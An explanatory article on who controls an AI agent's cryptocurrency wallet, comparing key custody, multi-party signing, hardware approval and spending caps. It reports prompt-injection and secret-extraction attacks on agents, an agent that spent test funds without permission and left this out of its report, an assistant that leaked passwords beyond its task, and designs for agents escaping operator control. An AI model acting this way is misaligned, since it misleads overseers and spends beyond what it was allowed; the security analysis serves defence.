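# Who controls an AI agent that holds a cryptocurrency wallet

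## What it means for an AI agent to hold a wallet

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, the machine it runs on and the accounts it can use. Some agents can spend cryptocurrency, which is money recorded in a public ledger rather than at a bank. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes the most famous of them, Terminal of Truths. This agent received a wallet containing a joke currency named GOAT and, by promoting the coin, helped push the value past $1 million.

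An AI agent's operator is the person or company that runs it and can normally change or stop it. The operator usually also decides who can access the money, but a server company or a coin's issuer may influence this as well, so "control" covers several different abilities.

Definitions of a financial agent vary. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, reserves the term for systems built on language models that keep financial assets over time, plan and execute transactions, need no human approval for each one, and deal with outside systems such as exchanges. This excludes trading tools that wait for a person to confirm, chatbots that only advise, and bots that follow fixed rules. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, defines agents by economic power, so even a simple script may count if it can move assets. Gong's definition is more useful for questions of custody, because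 a key works the same way whatever program uses it. Whether the program uses a language model still matters, because strangers can influence the model through the text it reads. Marino and Juels cite AIxbt, an agent that sent about $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency to an attacker who had inserted commands into its input.

### Keys, addresses and the ledger

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, using shared rules to agree on its contents. Ethereum, one of the largest, is the example here. Each Ethereum account is identified by an address, written as 0x followed by 40 hexadecimal characters. An ordinary account has a private key, a secret number that software usually picks at random. The software computes a public key from the private key and the address from the public key, and nobody can reverse these calculations.

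The holder of a private key spends funds by using the key to sign the details of the transfer. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it. The transfer requires no name or password. *Ethereum accounts*, a page in Ethereum's developer documentation, says, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". A wallet is the software or contract through which people and programs use keys and move funds. The money itself is an entry on the ledger, and an agent that "holds a wallet" has at most some way of obtaining a signature.

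Two people with copies of the same private key have equal power over the account, and the network cannot distinguish between them. Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, contrasts this with the access keys of ordinary web services, which a company can restrict to certain uses. A private key is closer to cash, because anyone who has it can spend the account's funds.

Some addresses have no private key. They belong to smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that can hold funds and release them only as their code allows. A contract runs only when a transaction calls it. Its code cannot change after deployment, but designers often get around this with a proxy, a contract that forwards calls to a second contract. The proxy's administrator can replace that second contract with a new one.

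Most tokens are balances that a smart contract records in its own table of owners. (Here "token" always means the asset, not the unit of text that an AI model processes.) A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed, usually at one US dollar. Agents use USDC, a stablecoin issued by the company Circle, in most of the payments described below. Stablecoin contracts allow issuers to bar addresses and to freeze or confiscate funds, as Marino and Juels note, so stablecoins are an exception to the usual picture of cryptocurrency as money nobody can block. A token that someone launches around an agent isn't tied to the dollar, and its price is whatever buyers will pay.

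Payments on Ethereum become harder to undo in stages. The network relies on validators, computers whose owners have deposited ether, its currency, as a bond. Validators can add a block of transactions in each 12-second slot, and they vote on the chain in rounds of 32 slots. A block is final after two rounds in which at least two-thirds of the deposited ether backs it. Ben Edgington, who coordinates the effort to shorten this wait, puts the minimum at 12.8 minutes and the average at 16. Under a newer rule, a block can be provisionally confirmed in about 13 seconds, without the full guarantee. Reversing a final block would cost the attackers at least a third of all deposited ether, almost 13 million by Edgington's count.

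The sender cannot use those 16 minutes to cancel the payment. Once a block contains the payment, no intermediary can reverse it, and a sender who regrets it can usually only ask for the money back. Marino and Juels give the example of Lobstar Wilde, an agent that tried to tip someone about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000.

### One payment, from output to ledger

When an agent has to pay 10 USDC for a set of market data, its language model only writes a structured request, a few lines of text with the name of an operation, an amount and a recipient. Other code makes the payment. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this division of labour, in which the developer specifies which operations the model can request.

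The surrounding software reads the request and can refuse it, ask a person, or pass it to the signer, the component that uses the private key. The signer may be a short piece of code next to the agent or a service at another company. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, sells a wallet that uses such a service, which keeps the private keys in Coinbase's infrastructure and enforces spending limits before a transaction goes out. In Base's *Wallet setup*, a guide for users of Coinbase's blockchain Base, the owner types "Send 10 USDC" to an agent that never sees the key. Someone could trick such an agent into making a bad payment but could not get the key from it.

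The signer receives a transaction that is less readable than that instruction. In a direct stablecoin transfer, the transaction goes to the token's contract, not to the seller. The seller's address and the amount are in a data field, a string of hexadecimal digits whose first four bytes select the function to run. Ethereum's documentation page *Transactions* warns of "blind signing", approving data whose effect the signer cannot easily verify, and describes a standard that lets wallets translate the bytes into plain language.

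After signing, the software broadcasts the transaction. Computers on the network check the signature and the sender's funds and add the transaction to a pool of pending ones. A validator includes it in a block, the token contract runs, and 10 USDC moves from one row of the contract's table to another. Circle's *Signing and authorization models* treats authorising, signing and broadcasting as separate steps and warns that a submitted transaction is not yet final. Software that does not distinguish submitted transactions from final ones may pay twice.

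Many agents sign payments but leave it to someone else to broadcast them. Under x402, a payment protocol from Coinbase, the seller's server answers a request with its price and address. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation that names the payer, the payee, the amount, a time window and a single-use number. A third party called a facilitator then submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. According to *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), the token contract checks only the fields in the signed message. If the user told the agent to buy one particular dataset, that condition binds the payment only if somebody has encoded it in what the wallet signs.

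You et al. call the difference between the user's terms and the enforceable ones the authority gap. They ran 31,800 trials on local copies of deployed contract code, and every result matched their analysis of which terms each payment method enforces. They also sampled 26,653 completed USDC authorisations on Base and found that 98.7% used a route open to anyone who held the signature. The risk is limited because a stranger with such a signature cannot raise the amount or redirect the money. But the stranger can submit it, and because the one-use number in the authorisation is normally random, a seller could be led to credit the payment to a different order at the same price. Replacing the random number with a hash, a short fingerprint of the order's terms, prevents the payment from being credited to the wrong order.

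The study assumes the payer's key is secure and does not cover attacks on the agent before it signs. Those attacks are the larger worry for a treasury, because a signature is valid even if the payment is foolish.

### The parts of an agent and the people behind them

Every part of this chain belongs to somebody. The model usually runs on the servers of the company that made it or of a reseller. The software, which holds the agent's instructions, memory and list of permitted operations, runs on a host machine that is often rented. Accounts for email, social media and the model itself connect the agent to the outside world. The wallet may depend on a company that stores its key. Gong calls this layered delegation, in which a person delegates to an agent, the agent relies on a model, a wallet operator and data services, and each of these relies on further suppliers.

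In a hypothetical example, an operator runs an agent on a rented server, using another company's model. The agent's wallet holds its treasury of $1,000,000 in stablecoins. The operator created the wallet, keeps the private key, and has put a copy on the server so that the software can sign payments at any hour. The agent also has an associated token that is publicly traded. Token holders bought it on the market, which gave them neither a key nor a vote. The treasury would still hold $1,000,000 if the token's price doubled.

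Control of this agent can mean any of four powers. The power to sign is the ability to obtain a valid signature from the wallet. The power to stop is the ability to halt the agent or only its spending. The power to change is the ability to alter the model, the instructions or any rules the wallet enforces. The power to benefit is the ability to receive the money or what it earns.

| Party in the invented example | Sign | Stop | Change | Benefit |
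|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | The agent, and the spending if no one else has the key | Instructions, software and choice of model | Can take the treasury |
| Server company | Only by copying the key from its machine | The agent, by switching off the server | Only by tampering with the machine | Rent |
| Model company | No | The agent, until the operator connects another model | The model's behaviour | Usage fees |
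| Stablecoin issuer | No | The spending, by freezing the address | The token contract's rules, where it has kept that right | No ordinary share of the treasury |
| Token holders | No | No | No | Only through the token's price |

The agent is not in the table because its position is unusual. Its output can trigger a signature, so in practice it can spend the whole $1,000,000, but it does so through software that the operator can rewrite at any time.

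Even if the server company shuts down the agent, the operator still has the key and can empty the wallet from a laptop. If a stablecoin issuer freezes the address, the agent can keep posting and planning but has no money to move. If the operator used a wallet company that kept the only key, that company could block payments by refusing to sign them, but the operator could still change the agent's instructions.

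Some designs deliberately separate the powers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a scheme for agents that earn enough to rent new servers and copy themselves. In one version, each copy controls its own wallet and keeps all its revenue, so the developer has neither control nor profit. In another, the copy keeps a private wallet for its running costs and, once the balance passes a threshold, pays part of the surplus into a second wallet shared with the developer.

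*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) proposes a design that limits an operator's power to change an agent. The weights of the agent's neural network, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are derived from the agent's private key. The Solana blockchain checks at every step that the weights match the key, and rejects a different network if the operator swaps one in. The paper acknowledges that the operator can still halt or seize the agent, because one host holds everything. Other designs split the key among several parties through multi-party computation (MPC), seal it inside isolated hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE), or require several people to approve decisions through a multisig or vote on them through a DAO.

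### Whether a wallet makes an agent autonomous

Companies that sell these wallets tend to describe them in grander terms. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* is subtitled "Give Your Agents the Power of Autonomy". A survey by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of academic and industry researchers, lists this claim among the field's misconceptions and traces it to a word with two meanings (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

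Allen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of autonomy. A system has intelligence autonomy, the sense used in AI research, if it acts on its own perception, learning and experience and does not just follow a script. A smart contract has execution autonomy, the sense used in blockchain work, if outsiders cannot easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. A wallet gives an agent neither kind, because it does not make the model more intelligent and an administrator can still switch off the server. A wallet does add automation, the ability to trade and pay without a person approving each step. Automation does not need a blockchain, since software already operates conventional financial accounts. Allen and colleagues do accept a weaker claim, that a blockchain can treat an agent's payment exactly like a person's and make it hard to suppress.

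*Self-Sovereign Agent* makes the best objection. It argues that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet under the blockchain's own rules, and that an agent with money can buy what it needs to keep running. Some language model services and cloud providers already accept cryptocurrency. On this view, a wallet contributes to execution autonomy but is not enough for it. That seems right, but much is still missing. The agent would also need hosting that the operator could not cancel and a key that the operator did not have. Even then, the issuer could freeze any stablecoins the agent held.

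The invented agent has none of this protection. If its operator stops paying for the server, the agent shuts down, but the $1,000,000 stays at the same address, where anyone with a copy of the key can spend it.

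## Who can use the private key

In the invented example, the rented server holds a copy of the private key, so the operator, the agent's software and anyone who breaks into the server can all sign with it. Blockaid, a blockchain security company, traces nearly 75% of the money lost to cryptocurrency exploits in the first half of 2026 to compromised private keys, according to The Block's *Coldcard bitcoin exploit exposes crypto's 'original sin' of private keys* (2026). The figure covers the whole industry, not just agents.

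CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, suggests judging a wallet by who can sign, who can recover access and who can stop it. For an agent's treasury, it also matters what happens when one of those people or companies disappears. A stablecoin's issuer can freeze it under every arrangement below, so the comparison leaves issuers out.

### The operator signs

In the simplest arrangement, the agent proposes payments and the operator signs them, by hand or with a program on a machine that the agent cannot reach. The operator can sign alone and can block any payment by not signing it. If the operator dies without leaving a copy of the key, the $1,000,000 stays visible on the ledger but nobody can move it. A friend with a copy could recover the money, but could also have taken it at any time before the operator died.

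A thief who gets the operator's key can do anything the operator can do with it. Rekt (2026), a newsletter about cryptocurrency thefts, describes a theft from Wasabi Protocol, a financial service that did not involve an AI agent. One key controlled more than a dozen of its vaults on four blockchains. In April 2026 someone obtained that key and took $5.9 million in three minutes, without exploiting any fault in the code.

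The operator may also hold keys to other people's money. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, investigated LootBot, a service that created wallets for its customers and traded from them automatically. Customers could pay either $30 a month per wallet or a fifth of the wallets' earnings. To collect that fifth, the service had to be able to move the customers' funds. Anyone who runs an agent for clients and takes a share of its profits directly from the wallet would need the same ability.

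### The agent can read the key

Putting the key where the agent's software can read it, as in the invented example, is easy, and it lets the agent keep trading if the operator disappears, as long as someone pays for the server and the model. But more parties can then sign transactions. The operator, the agent, the server's administrator and any stranger who persuades the agent to reveal the key can each do so alone.

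In February 2026, a private key that the agent Owockibot could reach became public. About $2,100 disappeared from the wallet, and the operator disconnected the agent. A larger balance controlled by the same key would have been equally exposed.

Disconnecting an agent prevents further leaks but doesn't secure a private key that has already leaked. The operator of an ordinary blockchain account can't cancel its key and issue another for the same address, so they have to create a new address and move the remaining funds there before someone else takes them. Anyone with the leaked key can also take money sent to the old address later.

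A language model that can read a secret can often be made to reveal it. In early 2026 the developer Lucas Valbuena ran a security test on OpenClaw, a popular framework for building agents, and The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* reported the results. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the model, 84% of attempts to extract hidden information worked, as did 91% of attempts to slip in commands. The framework scored 2 out of 100 with that model and 39 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Both models are now old, and the test targeted instructions and configuration files, not wallet keys in particular.

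The Decoder advises developers to keep secrets out of the agent's configuration files and supply them through environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. This helps only if the agent does not read the variables too. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine review, searched the computer's variables instead, and exposed working passwords. The assistant could also have read a wallet key stored there.

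A better remedy is to sign transactions in a separate program from the one that runs the agent. MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payments company, offers a design in which the agent submits a transaction to an isolated signing process and gets back a signature, while the key stays in that process. If the isolation works as intended, the agent cannot reveal the key even if it publishes everything it knows. However, both programs run on the same computer, and whoever administers it may be able to read the memory of both. Sealing the key inside special hardware is meant to prevent that too.

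Isolating the key does not remove copies of it elsewhere. Circle lets developers create a local wallet by importing an existing private key or a recovery phrase, a list of words from which wallet software can regenerate keys. The person who typed in the phrase still has it, and can use it to restore the wallet after a server failure or to empty the wallet without involving the agent.

### A wallet company signs on request

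A company can also hold the key, as in the Coinbase wallet described earlier, so that the key is never on the agent's machine. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a thread on Ethereum's research forum, describes the problem such designs try to solve. An agent often needs a powerful rented server, but the funds should stay safe even if someone takes over that server. One contributor to the thread argues for the ordinary key services that cloud companies such as Amazon already sell. These services sign through an interface without handing over the key, and they can restrict where requests come from.

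If a separate signing service holds the key, an intruder on the agent's server cannot copy it but can still ask the service to sign, because the request comes from a machine that has permission. The operator can stop this by withdrawing the permission, which would not stop an intruder who had a copy of the key.

A company that can block payments because it holds the whole key can technically also sign them on its own. Only its contracts and internal controls prevent this. If the operator disappears, an heir or a court can at least contact the company. If the company disappears, the treasury is out of reach unless the operator has exported the key or arranged another way to recover it. Exporting the key ends the dependence on the company, but it also lets whoever holds the exported key bypass all the company's checks.

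Access to these wallets depends on an ordinary login, which deserves as much attention as the cryptography. Coinbase emails the user a six-digit code. Its instructions for agents state that an agent with access to the mailbox can read the code directly and should otherwise ask the user for it. Circle also uses email codes, but its *Quickstart* warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, because anyone who can read the inbox can log in to the wallet.

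Circle's advice is safer, but it can leave the agent locked out of its wallet. A login lasts 28 days, according to Circle's *Wallet operations*, so if the operator disappears, an agent that cannot read the mailbox loses the use of its wallet within four weeks. Circle confirms that an agent that can read the mailbox can log in again and then perform all wallet operations. That agent could keep spending for as long as the email account exists.

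### Several parties hold shares of the key

Multi-party computation (MPC) allows several parties to sign with a private key that none of them has in full. In a simplified example, numbers wrap round after 96, so 97 counts as 0 and 98 as 1. The private key is 41. One party holds the share 68 and the other holds 70, which add up to 138 and wrap round to 41. Neither party can work out the key from its own share, because the other share could be any number from 0 to 96.

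In a common type of signature called Schnorr, the signer computes *s* = *r* + *e* × *k*, where *k* is the private key, *r* is a random number used only once, and *e* is a number that depends on the message. Suppose *e* is 3. The holder of 68 picks the random number 10 and computes 10 + 3 × 68 = 214, which wraps round to 20. The holder of 70 picks 20 and computes 20 + 3 × 70 = 230, which wraps round to 36. They add the results and get 56. Someone with the whole key and the random number 30 would compute 30 + 3 × 41 = 153, which also wraps round to 56. The two parties have produced a normal signature without adding 68 to 70.

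Real keys have up to 78 digits. Ordinary Ethereum accounts use another type of signature, ECDSA, whose formula multiplies secret numbers together, so joint signing takes more steps. The result still looks like any other signature, so an outsider cannot tell from the ledger how many parties took part.

A two-of-two arrangement requires both shares, which makes theft harder but accidental loss more likely. Suppose that in a given year a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining any one key or share, that its holder has a 5% chance of losing it, and that all these events are independent. A single key without a backup then carries a 5% risk of theft and a 5% risk of loss. With two-of-two, the chance that a thief obtains both shares is 0.25%, but the chance of losing at least one share, which makes the money inaccessible, is 9.75%. The two risks add up to 10% in both cases, so on these numbers splitting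 the key in two reduces the risk of theft but does not make the treasury safer overall.

A two-of-three arrangement does better because the money is stolen only if a thief gets at least two shares and stranded only if the holders lose at least two. Each has a probability of about 0.7%. The Binance Wallet works this way, according to The Block's *MPC Wallet*, so a user who loses a device may still recover the account. Cobo's *Key features* describes MPC wallets whose owners can handle recovery themselves or bring in a security firm or an insurer. But any two holders who can recover the funds without the third can also steal them. An operator that keeps two of the three shares can sign alone, so the split protects nobody from defection, the deliberate misuse of control against people who relied on it.

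#### Circle's two-of-two wallet

Circle sells a wallet for agents based on two-of-two MPC, and its *Agent Platform Terms of Use* define it as a two-of-two wallet. Circle states that the agent never sees the key shares and that the company cannot move funds without the user's authorisation. These descriptions come from Circle, not from an outside audit.

Circle hosts both of the computers that take part in signing for this family of wallets, and the user contributes a login rather than a share of the key. The calculation above assumed independent risks, but a bankruptcy, a court order or a dishonest administrator at Circle could affect both computers. The wallet's protection against Circle itself therefore depends on how firmly the login is tied to one of the shares.

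In the version of the wallet that uses a PIN, users who forget both the PIN and the answers to their security questions permanently lose their assets, because Circle cannot restore access. If that is accurate, it is indirect evidence that Circle cannot sign for those users, since a company able to sign could send the assets to a new address. The same inference does not apply to the agent wallet, because it uses an email code that Circle generates and sends itself.

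Circle screens transfers against sanctions lists before submitting them and blocks those that involve a listed party. It also enforces any spending limits the user has set. The 28-day login lets the agent pay without a person present, although Circle does not recommend the underlying product for automated transactions without a user.

Developers can divide control of the key by using another Circle product, in which Circle can run one signing computer while the customer runs the other. Either side can then block a signature, and neither can sign alone. The customer can also run both computers, which removes the dependence on Circle and returns full control to the operator. All of these arrangements can be called "two-of-two", so people who rely on the agent should ask who runs each computer.

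#### Shares held by copies of the agent

A proposal in the research forum thread uses MPC differently. Several servers each run a copy of the agent and hold one share of its key. The copies must agree on a transaction before they sign it together, so someone who takes over one server cannot spend the wallet's funds. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* acknowledges the cost of running the same agent several times.

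The design protects better against a faulty or malicious server than against a poor decision by the model. If every copy uses the same model and reads the same misleading message, they may all approve the same bad payment. Language models do not always give the same answer twice, so honest copies may also disagree, and then the treasury cannot pay a legitimate bill. An operator who controls most of the servers can still sign any transaction.

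### A person confirms on a hardware device

A hardware wallet is a small device that stores a private key and signs transactions after its owner confirms them. Ledger, which makes these devices, released a toolkit for agents in July 2026. According to SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026), the agent can read balances and draft transactions on its own, but a person must approve each transfer on the device. The design is supposed to protect the funds even if an attacker controls all the agent's software. SC Media repeats this claim from another news report and did not test it.

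The person with the device can sign transactions alone and can block any transaction by refusing to sign. If that person disappears, the agent can keep drafting payments but cannot make any. Someone with the recovery phrase can restore the key on another device, but they could also use the phrase to take the treasury at any time.

Thefts from owners of hardware wallets are partial evidence about the general idea, though not about Ledger's toolkit. In the summer of 2026 thieves took about 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million, from more than 5,200 addresses whose owners used Coldcard, a device made by Coinkite, as Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Fortune*. PYMNTS's *Coldcard Breach Losses Now Exceed $115 Million* attributes the thefts to older versions of the device's software, in which a flaw unnoticed for five years made some recovery phrases less random than they should have been. Owners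 may have guarded their devices perfectly and still lost their bitcoin. Galaxy, a financial company whose researchers traced the stolen coins, concludes that a key is only as secure as the process that created it.

People can also approve the wrong thing, so human approval is a safeguard only if the person can see what the transaction will do. One hardware wallet owner lost more than $282 million in bitcoin and litecoin to a scam, according to the investigator ZachXBT, cited in Yellow's *How One Person Lost $282M In Crypto Despite Using Hardware Wallet Security* (2026). In the $1.46 billion theft from the exchange Bybit, attackers altered the wallet software so that it sent ether to their own address, according to Communications of the ACM.

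Approving each payment by hand is harder with an agent that pays often. If it makes 500 small purchases a day and a careful check takes 10 seconds, someone has to spend 83 minutes a day approving them, and will probably stop reading the details. Ledger's arrangement suits a treasury that makes a few large transfers, but an agent that pays for data per request needs a separate small balance that it can spend without approval.

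The forum thread suggests replacing the person with an automatic check. The server would attach a mathematical proof that the agent's published code had produced the transaction, and a phone or laptop holding the key would sign only if the proof was valid. According to the proposal, producing such proofs for large language models is still very demanding. A valid proof would show that the agent decided to make a payment, but not that the payment was sensible.

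### Spending through the agent

An outsider can move an agent's funds without the private key if the agent follows the outsider's instructions. AIXBT, the market commentator mentioned earlier, lost about 55 ether in a theft on 18 March 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* values the loss at about $106,200 and alleges that an intruder entered the agent's control dashboard and queued two fraudulent prompts, which led the agent to send the money. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) gives a similar account in a summary written by an AI system.

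This differs from Marino and Juels's account, in which the attacker inserted commands into the agent's input. The disagreement goes back to the day of the theft. In The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, blamed access to the dashboard and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. The Block wrote that the attacker appeared to have manipulated the agent through social media posts, and did not rule out a scam. Nobody had yet published a detailed technical explanation.

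The dashboard explanation has become the standard one, but it comes from the maintainer, who had a reason to prefer it. A stolen login is easy to fix, whereas an agent that strangers can persuade to give them money is a defective product. AIXBT's associated token fell by more than 21% that day. Under either explanation, the attacker spent from the wallet without first obtaining its key. The team called it a simulation wallet and used it to build model portfolios, but it evidently contained real ether.

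After the theft, the team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys. Closing the dashboard would have been enough if the intruder could only give orders. Replacing the keys was also sensible, because an intruder who can command an agent may also be able to read its files.

A dashboard is one of several ways an outsider can get access to an agent. The Decoder reports that one person's scan of the internet found 954 copies of OpenClaw with an open control port, many of which required no login. Anyone who found such a port might have been able to give the agent instructions as if they were its operator, and moving the key to Circle or Coinbase would not have closed the port.

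An agent with access to a wallet can spend from it without being told to. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent at OpenAI that spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation and then left the spending out of its report. The agent could already use the wallet, so it did not have to steal a key. Because an agent may omit spending from its reports, the public ledger is a better record for operators than the agent's own account.

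Lobstar Wilde, the agent that mistakenly gave away $450,000 worth of tokens, also had direct access to its funds. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the agent's operator, pashpashpash, recalls giving it a social media account, trading tools and money to use as it liked. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and directed the trading fees to its wallet. This increased the amount the agent was allowed to spend, though the operator had not decided to trust it with more.

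Holding a key and commanding the agent that uses it are therefore separate powers that call for different remedies. Someone who has copied the key can spend the funds even when the agent is off, until the funds are moved to another address. Someone who can only command the agent can do just as much damage, but only until the operator blocks their access or switches the agent off. MPC and isolated signing protect the key but will still sign a bad request from an agent with permission. Hardware confirmation requires a person to approve the request before it is signed, and spending limits can cap the amount.

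The table compares the arrangements on the assumption that nobody has made extra copies or backups, except where it mentions them.

| Arrangement | Who can sign alone | Who can block a payment | Who can recover the funds | If a party vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator holds the key | Operator | Operator | Operator, or anyone given a backup | Without the operator, nobody can move the funds |
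| Agent's software can read the key | Operator, agent, and anyone who copies the key | Nobody reliably, once the key has leaked | Anyone with the key who acts before a thief | Without the operator, the agent can spend until its server or model stops |
| Isolated signing on the agent's machine | Operator; possibly the machine's administrator | Whoever controls the signing process | Operator, from the original key or phrase | Without the operator, the agent can spend while the machine runs |
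| Wallet company holds the whole key | The company, technically | The company | The company, or the operator with an exported key | Without the company, the funds are stuck unless the operator exported the key |
| Two-of-two MPC, shares held separately | Nobody | Either holder | Both holders together | Without either holder, the funds are stuck |
| Circle's agent wallet, both machines at Circle | Nobody, according to Circle; a logged-in agent can request signatures | Circle | The user, while the login works | Without the operator, the agent can spend for up to 28 days, or longer if it can read the mailbox |
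| Two-of-three MPC, shares held separately | Nobody | Any two holders | Any two holders | The other two can continue, or take the funds |
| Person confirms on a hardware device | The person with the device | The person with the device | Anyone with the recovery phrase | Without that person, the agent can draft payments but not make them |

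## Limits on what the agent may spend

An operator can give an agent a second key that works only for small payments to known recipients. An ordinary blockchain account cannot support such a key, because it has only one private key and the network accepts any transfer signed with it. The operator therefore needs a smart account, a wallet that is a program on the blockchain and can enforce spending rules.

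### Delegating part of the wallet's power

In the invented example, the operator would move the $1,000,000 into a smart account, keep the owner's key at home and put only a session key on the server. A session key is a limited key that the account's program accepts and the owner can revoke. The agent can use it without anyone's approval, but the program checks each request against the owner's rules. Typical rules cap the amount, list the permitted recipients, restrict which contracts and functions the key can call, and set an expiry date. If the session key leaks, the owner can revoke it with one transaction, without moving the treasury.

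MetaMask, which makes a popular Ethereum wallet, publishes spending rules as small contracts that run before and after each action and can cancel it. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them. A delegation starts with unrestricted authority, and each rule removes some of it. If an owner limits the amount but forgets to restrict the recipient, the agent can pay anyone up to that amount.

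Ethereum also lets the owner of an ordinary account add a program to it, while keeping the same address, by signing an authorisation that names the program. The old private key still has full control of the account, so anyone with a copy can send transfers that bypass the program's rules. The server in the invented example already has a copy, so the operator would do better to open a new account with a new owner key.

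Signing one of these authorisations for a hostile program gives away every asset in the account. According to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, thieves used signed authorisations in October 2026 to attach their own code to a wallet belonging to the exchange Binance. Four minutes later, a single call moved more than 167,000 ether and $1.6 billion of the stablecoin USDT. Tomlin (2026), in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*, adds that the thieves emptied other addresses with regular transfers. Rules in a smart account would not have stopped someone who could sign with the owner's key.

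### One payment through the checks

Suppose the operator lets the session key spend USDC with five approved data sellers, up to $5,000 per calendar day, until the end of the year. The agent wants to buy the 10 USDC set of market data from the earlier example. Its software signs a request with the session key and sends it to the smart account, which runs these checks:

1. The signature comes from a session key that the owner has not revoked.
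2. The key has not expired.
3. The request calls the transfer function of the USDC contract.
4. The seller's address is on the list of permitted recipients.
5. The payment fits under the cap. The agent has already spent $4,985 that day, so the new total would be $4,995.

The account then makes the transfer and stores the new total. If the agent tries to buy a second set that day, which would bring the total to $5,005, the account cancels the whole transaction. No USDC moves, though somebody still pays the network fee for the failed attempt.

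None of these checks tests whether a purchase is sensible. A stranger who misled the agent could make it buy the same data 500 times in a day without breaking a rule. The recipient list would ensure that the money went to a data seller, which makes the trick less attractive unless the stranger is that seller.

### Rules on the blockchain and rules on a server

TON, a blockchain with close links to the messaging app Telegram, has a wallet for agents that enforces its rules on the blockchain. According to TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, the agent creates its own pair of keys and gives the user only the public one. The user then creates the wallet contract from an ordinary wallet, and the contract records the user's address as its owner. Without any company's approval, the owner can withdraw the money at any time, replace the agent's key, or end the agent's access by setting its key to zero.

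TON's contract has no spending cap. The agent fully controls its own wallet but has no access to the owner's main wallet, so the only limit on its spending is the amount the owner deposits. TON warns that an agent could spend the entire balance before the owner reacts. It also describes the contracts as an unaudited preview and recommends using a test network for experiments.

Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, announced in February 2026, offer spending limits. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists a maximum per session and controls on the size of each transaction. Coinbase's servers enforce these limits, so the blockchain receives an ordinary signature and has no record of them. The limits work only while Coinbase's software applies them and nobody has another way to use the key.

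A company's server can apply rules that are hard to write into a smart contract, such as sanctions screening or a dollar limit across many currencies. The company can correct a faulty rule quickly, but it can also remove a good one by accident. A rule in a smart contract keeps working, along with any mistakes in it, after the company that wrote it has closed. For a treasury that other people rely on, I would put more weight on rules they can inspect on the blockchain, provided someone competent has audited the code.

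Spending caps and recipient lists don't compensate anyone after a loss. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agent providers commit to such limits and back the commitment with a deposit.

### How much a thief can take

Suppose the session key has the $5,000 daily cap but no recipient list. A thief steals it at 11 p.m. on Monday, and the operator revokes it exactly three days later. The thief can take $5,000 in the last hour of Monday and another $5,000 on each of Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The total is $20,000 because those three days include parts of four calendar days.

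In general, if the cap is *c* per calendar day and revocation takes *d* whole days, the loss is at most *c* × (*d* + 1), or the whole treasury if that is smaller. You et al. count recurring permissions the same way, multiplying the amount per period by the number of periods the permission touches. They warn that a wallet showing only the daily figure understates what the person is granting. A cap on any 24-hour stretch would be slightly tighter, limiting the loss in this example to $15,000.

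The table applies the same arithmetic to several arrangements. Its last column covers an operator who has died or isn't paying attention.

| What the thief obtains | Greatest loss if the operator revokes the key after three days | Greatest loss if nobody revokes it |
|---|---|---|
| An unrestricted key that the contract lets the owner revoke | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A key limited to $5,000 per transaction | $1,000,000, in 200 payments | $1,000,000 |
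| A key limited to $5,000 per calendar day | $20,000 | $1,000,000, after 200 days |
| The same key with an expiry date 30 days away | $20,000 | $155,000 |
| An uncapped key to a separate wallet holding $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000, if nobody tops it up |

The separate wallet, TON's approach, limits the loss as well as the daily cap does, without needing anyone to react. But the thief can empty it in a minute, whereas the cap spreads the loss over four days and gives the operator a chance to save most of the money.

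The $20,000 figure depends on several assumptions. The rules must work as written, and the thief must not have the owner's key. The agent must have only one session key, since three keys with separate caps would allow $60,000. The cap must cover every way for money to leave the account, including bad trades and permissions that let somebody withdraw later. The operator must notice the theft and get a transaction revoking the key into a block within the three days. USDC must stay close to a dollar.

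A cap set in a volatile token gives the operator less control over dollar spending because the contract counts only tokens. Suppose the cap is 1,000 tokens a day when each is worth $5. If the price rises to $20, the agent can spend $20,000 a day, and the loss over four calendar days grows to $80,000. If the price falls to 50 cents, the agent can spend only $500 a day and may be unable to pay its bills. The contract could use a price feed to convert tokens into dollars, but anyone who could distort that feed could loosen the cap.

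### A valid signature can exceed what the person approved

Gong argues that the important question is whether every economically significant step stayed within the person's mandate, and that showing the account was authorised does not settle it. A paper by You and colleagues makes this idea precise by considering every sequence of transfers that someone holding a signed message could cause. The message respects the buyer's terms only if every transfer in those sequences goes to an approved payee, on the right network and in the right currency, and the total and timing stay within the buyer's limits.

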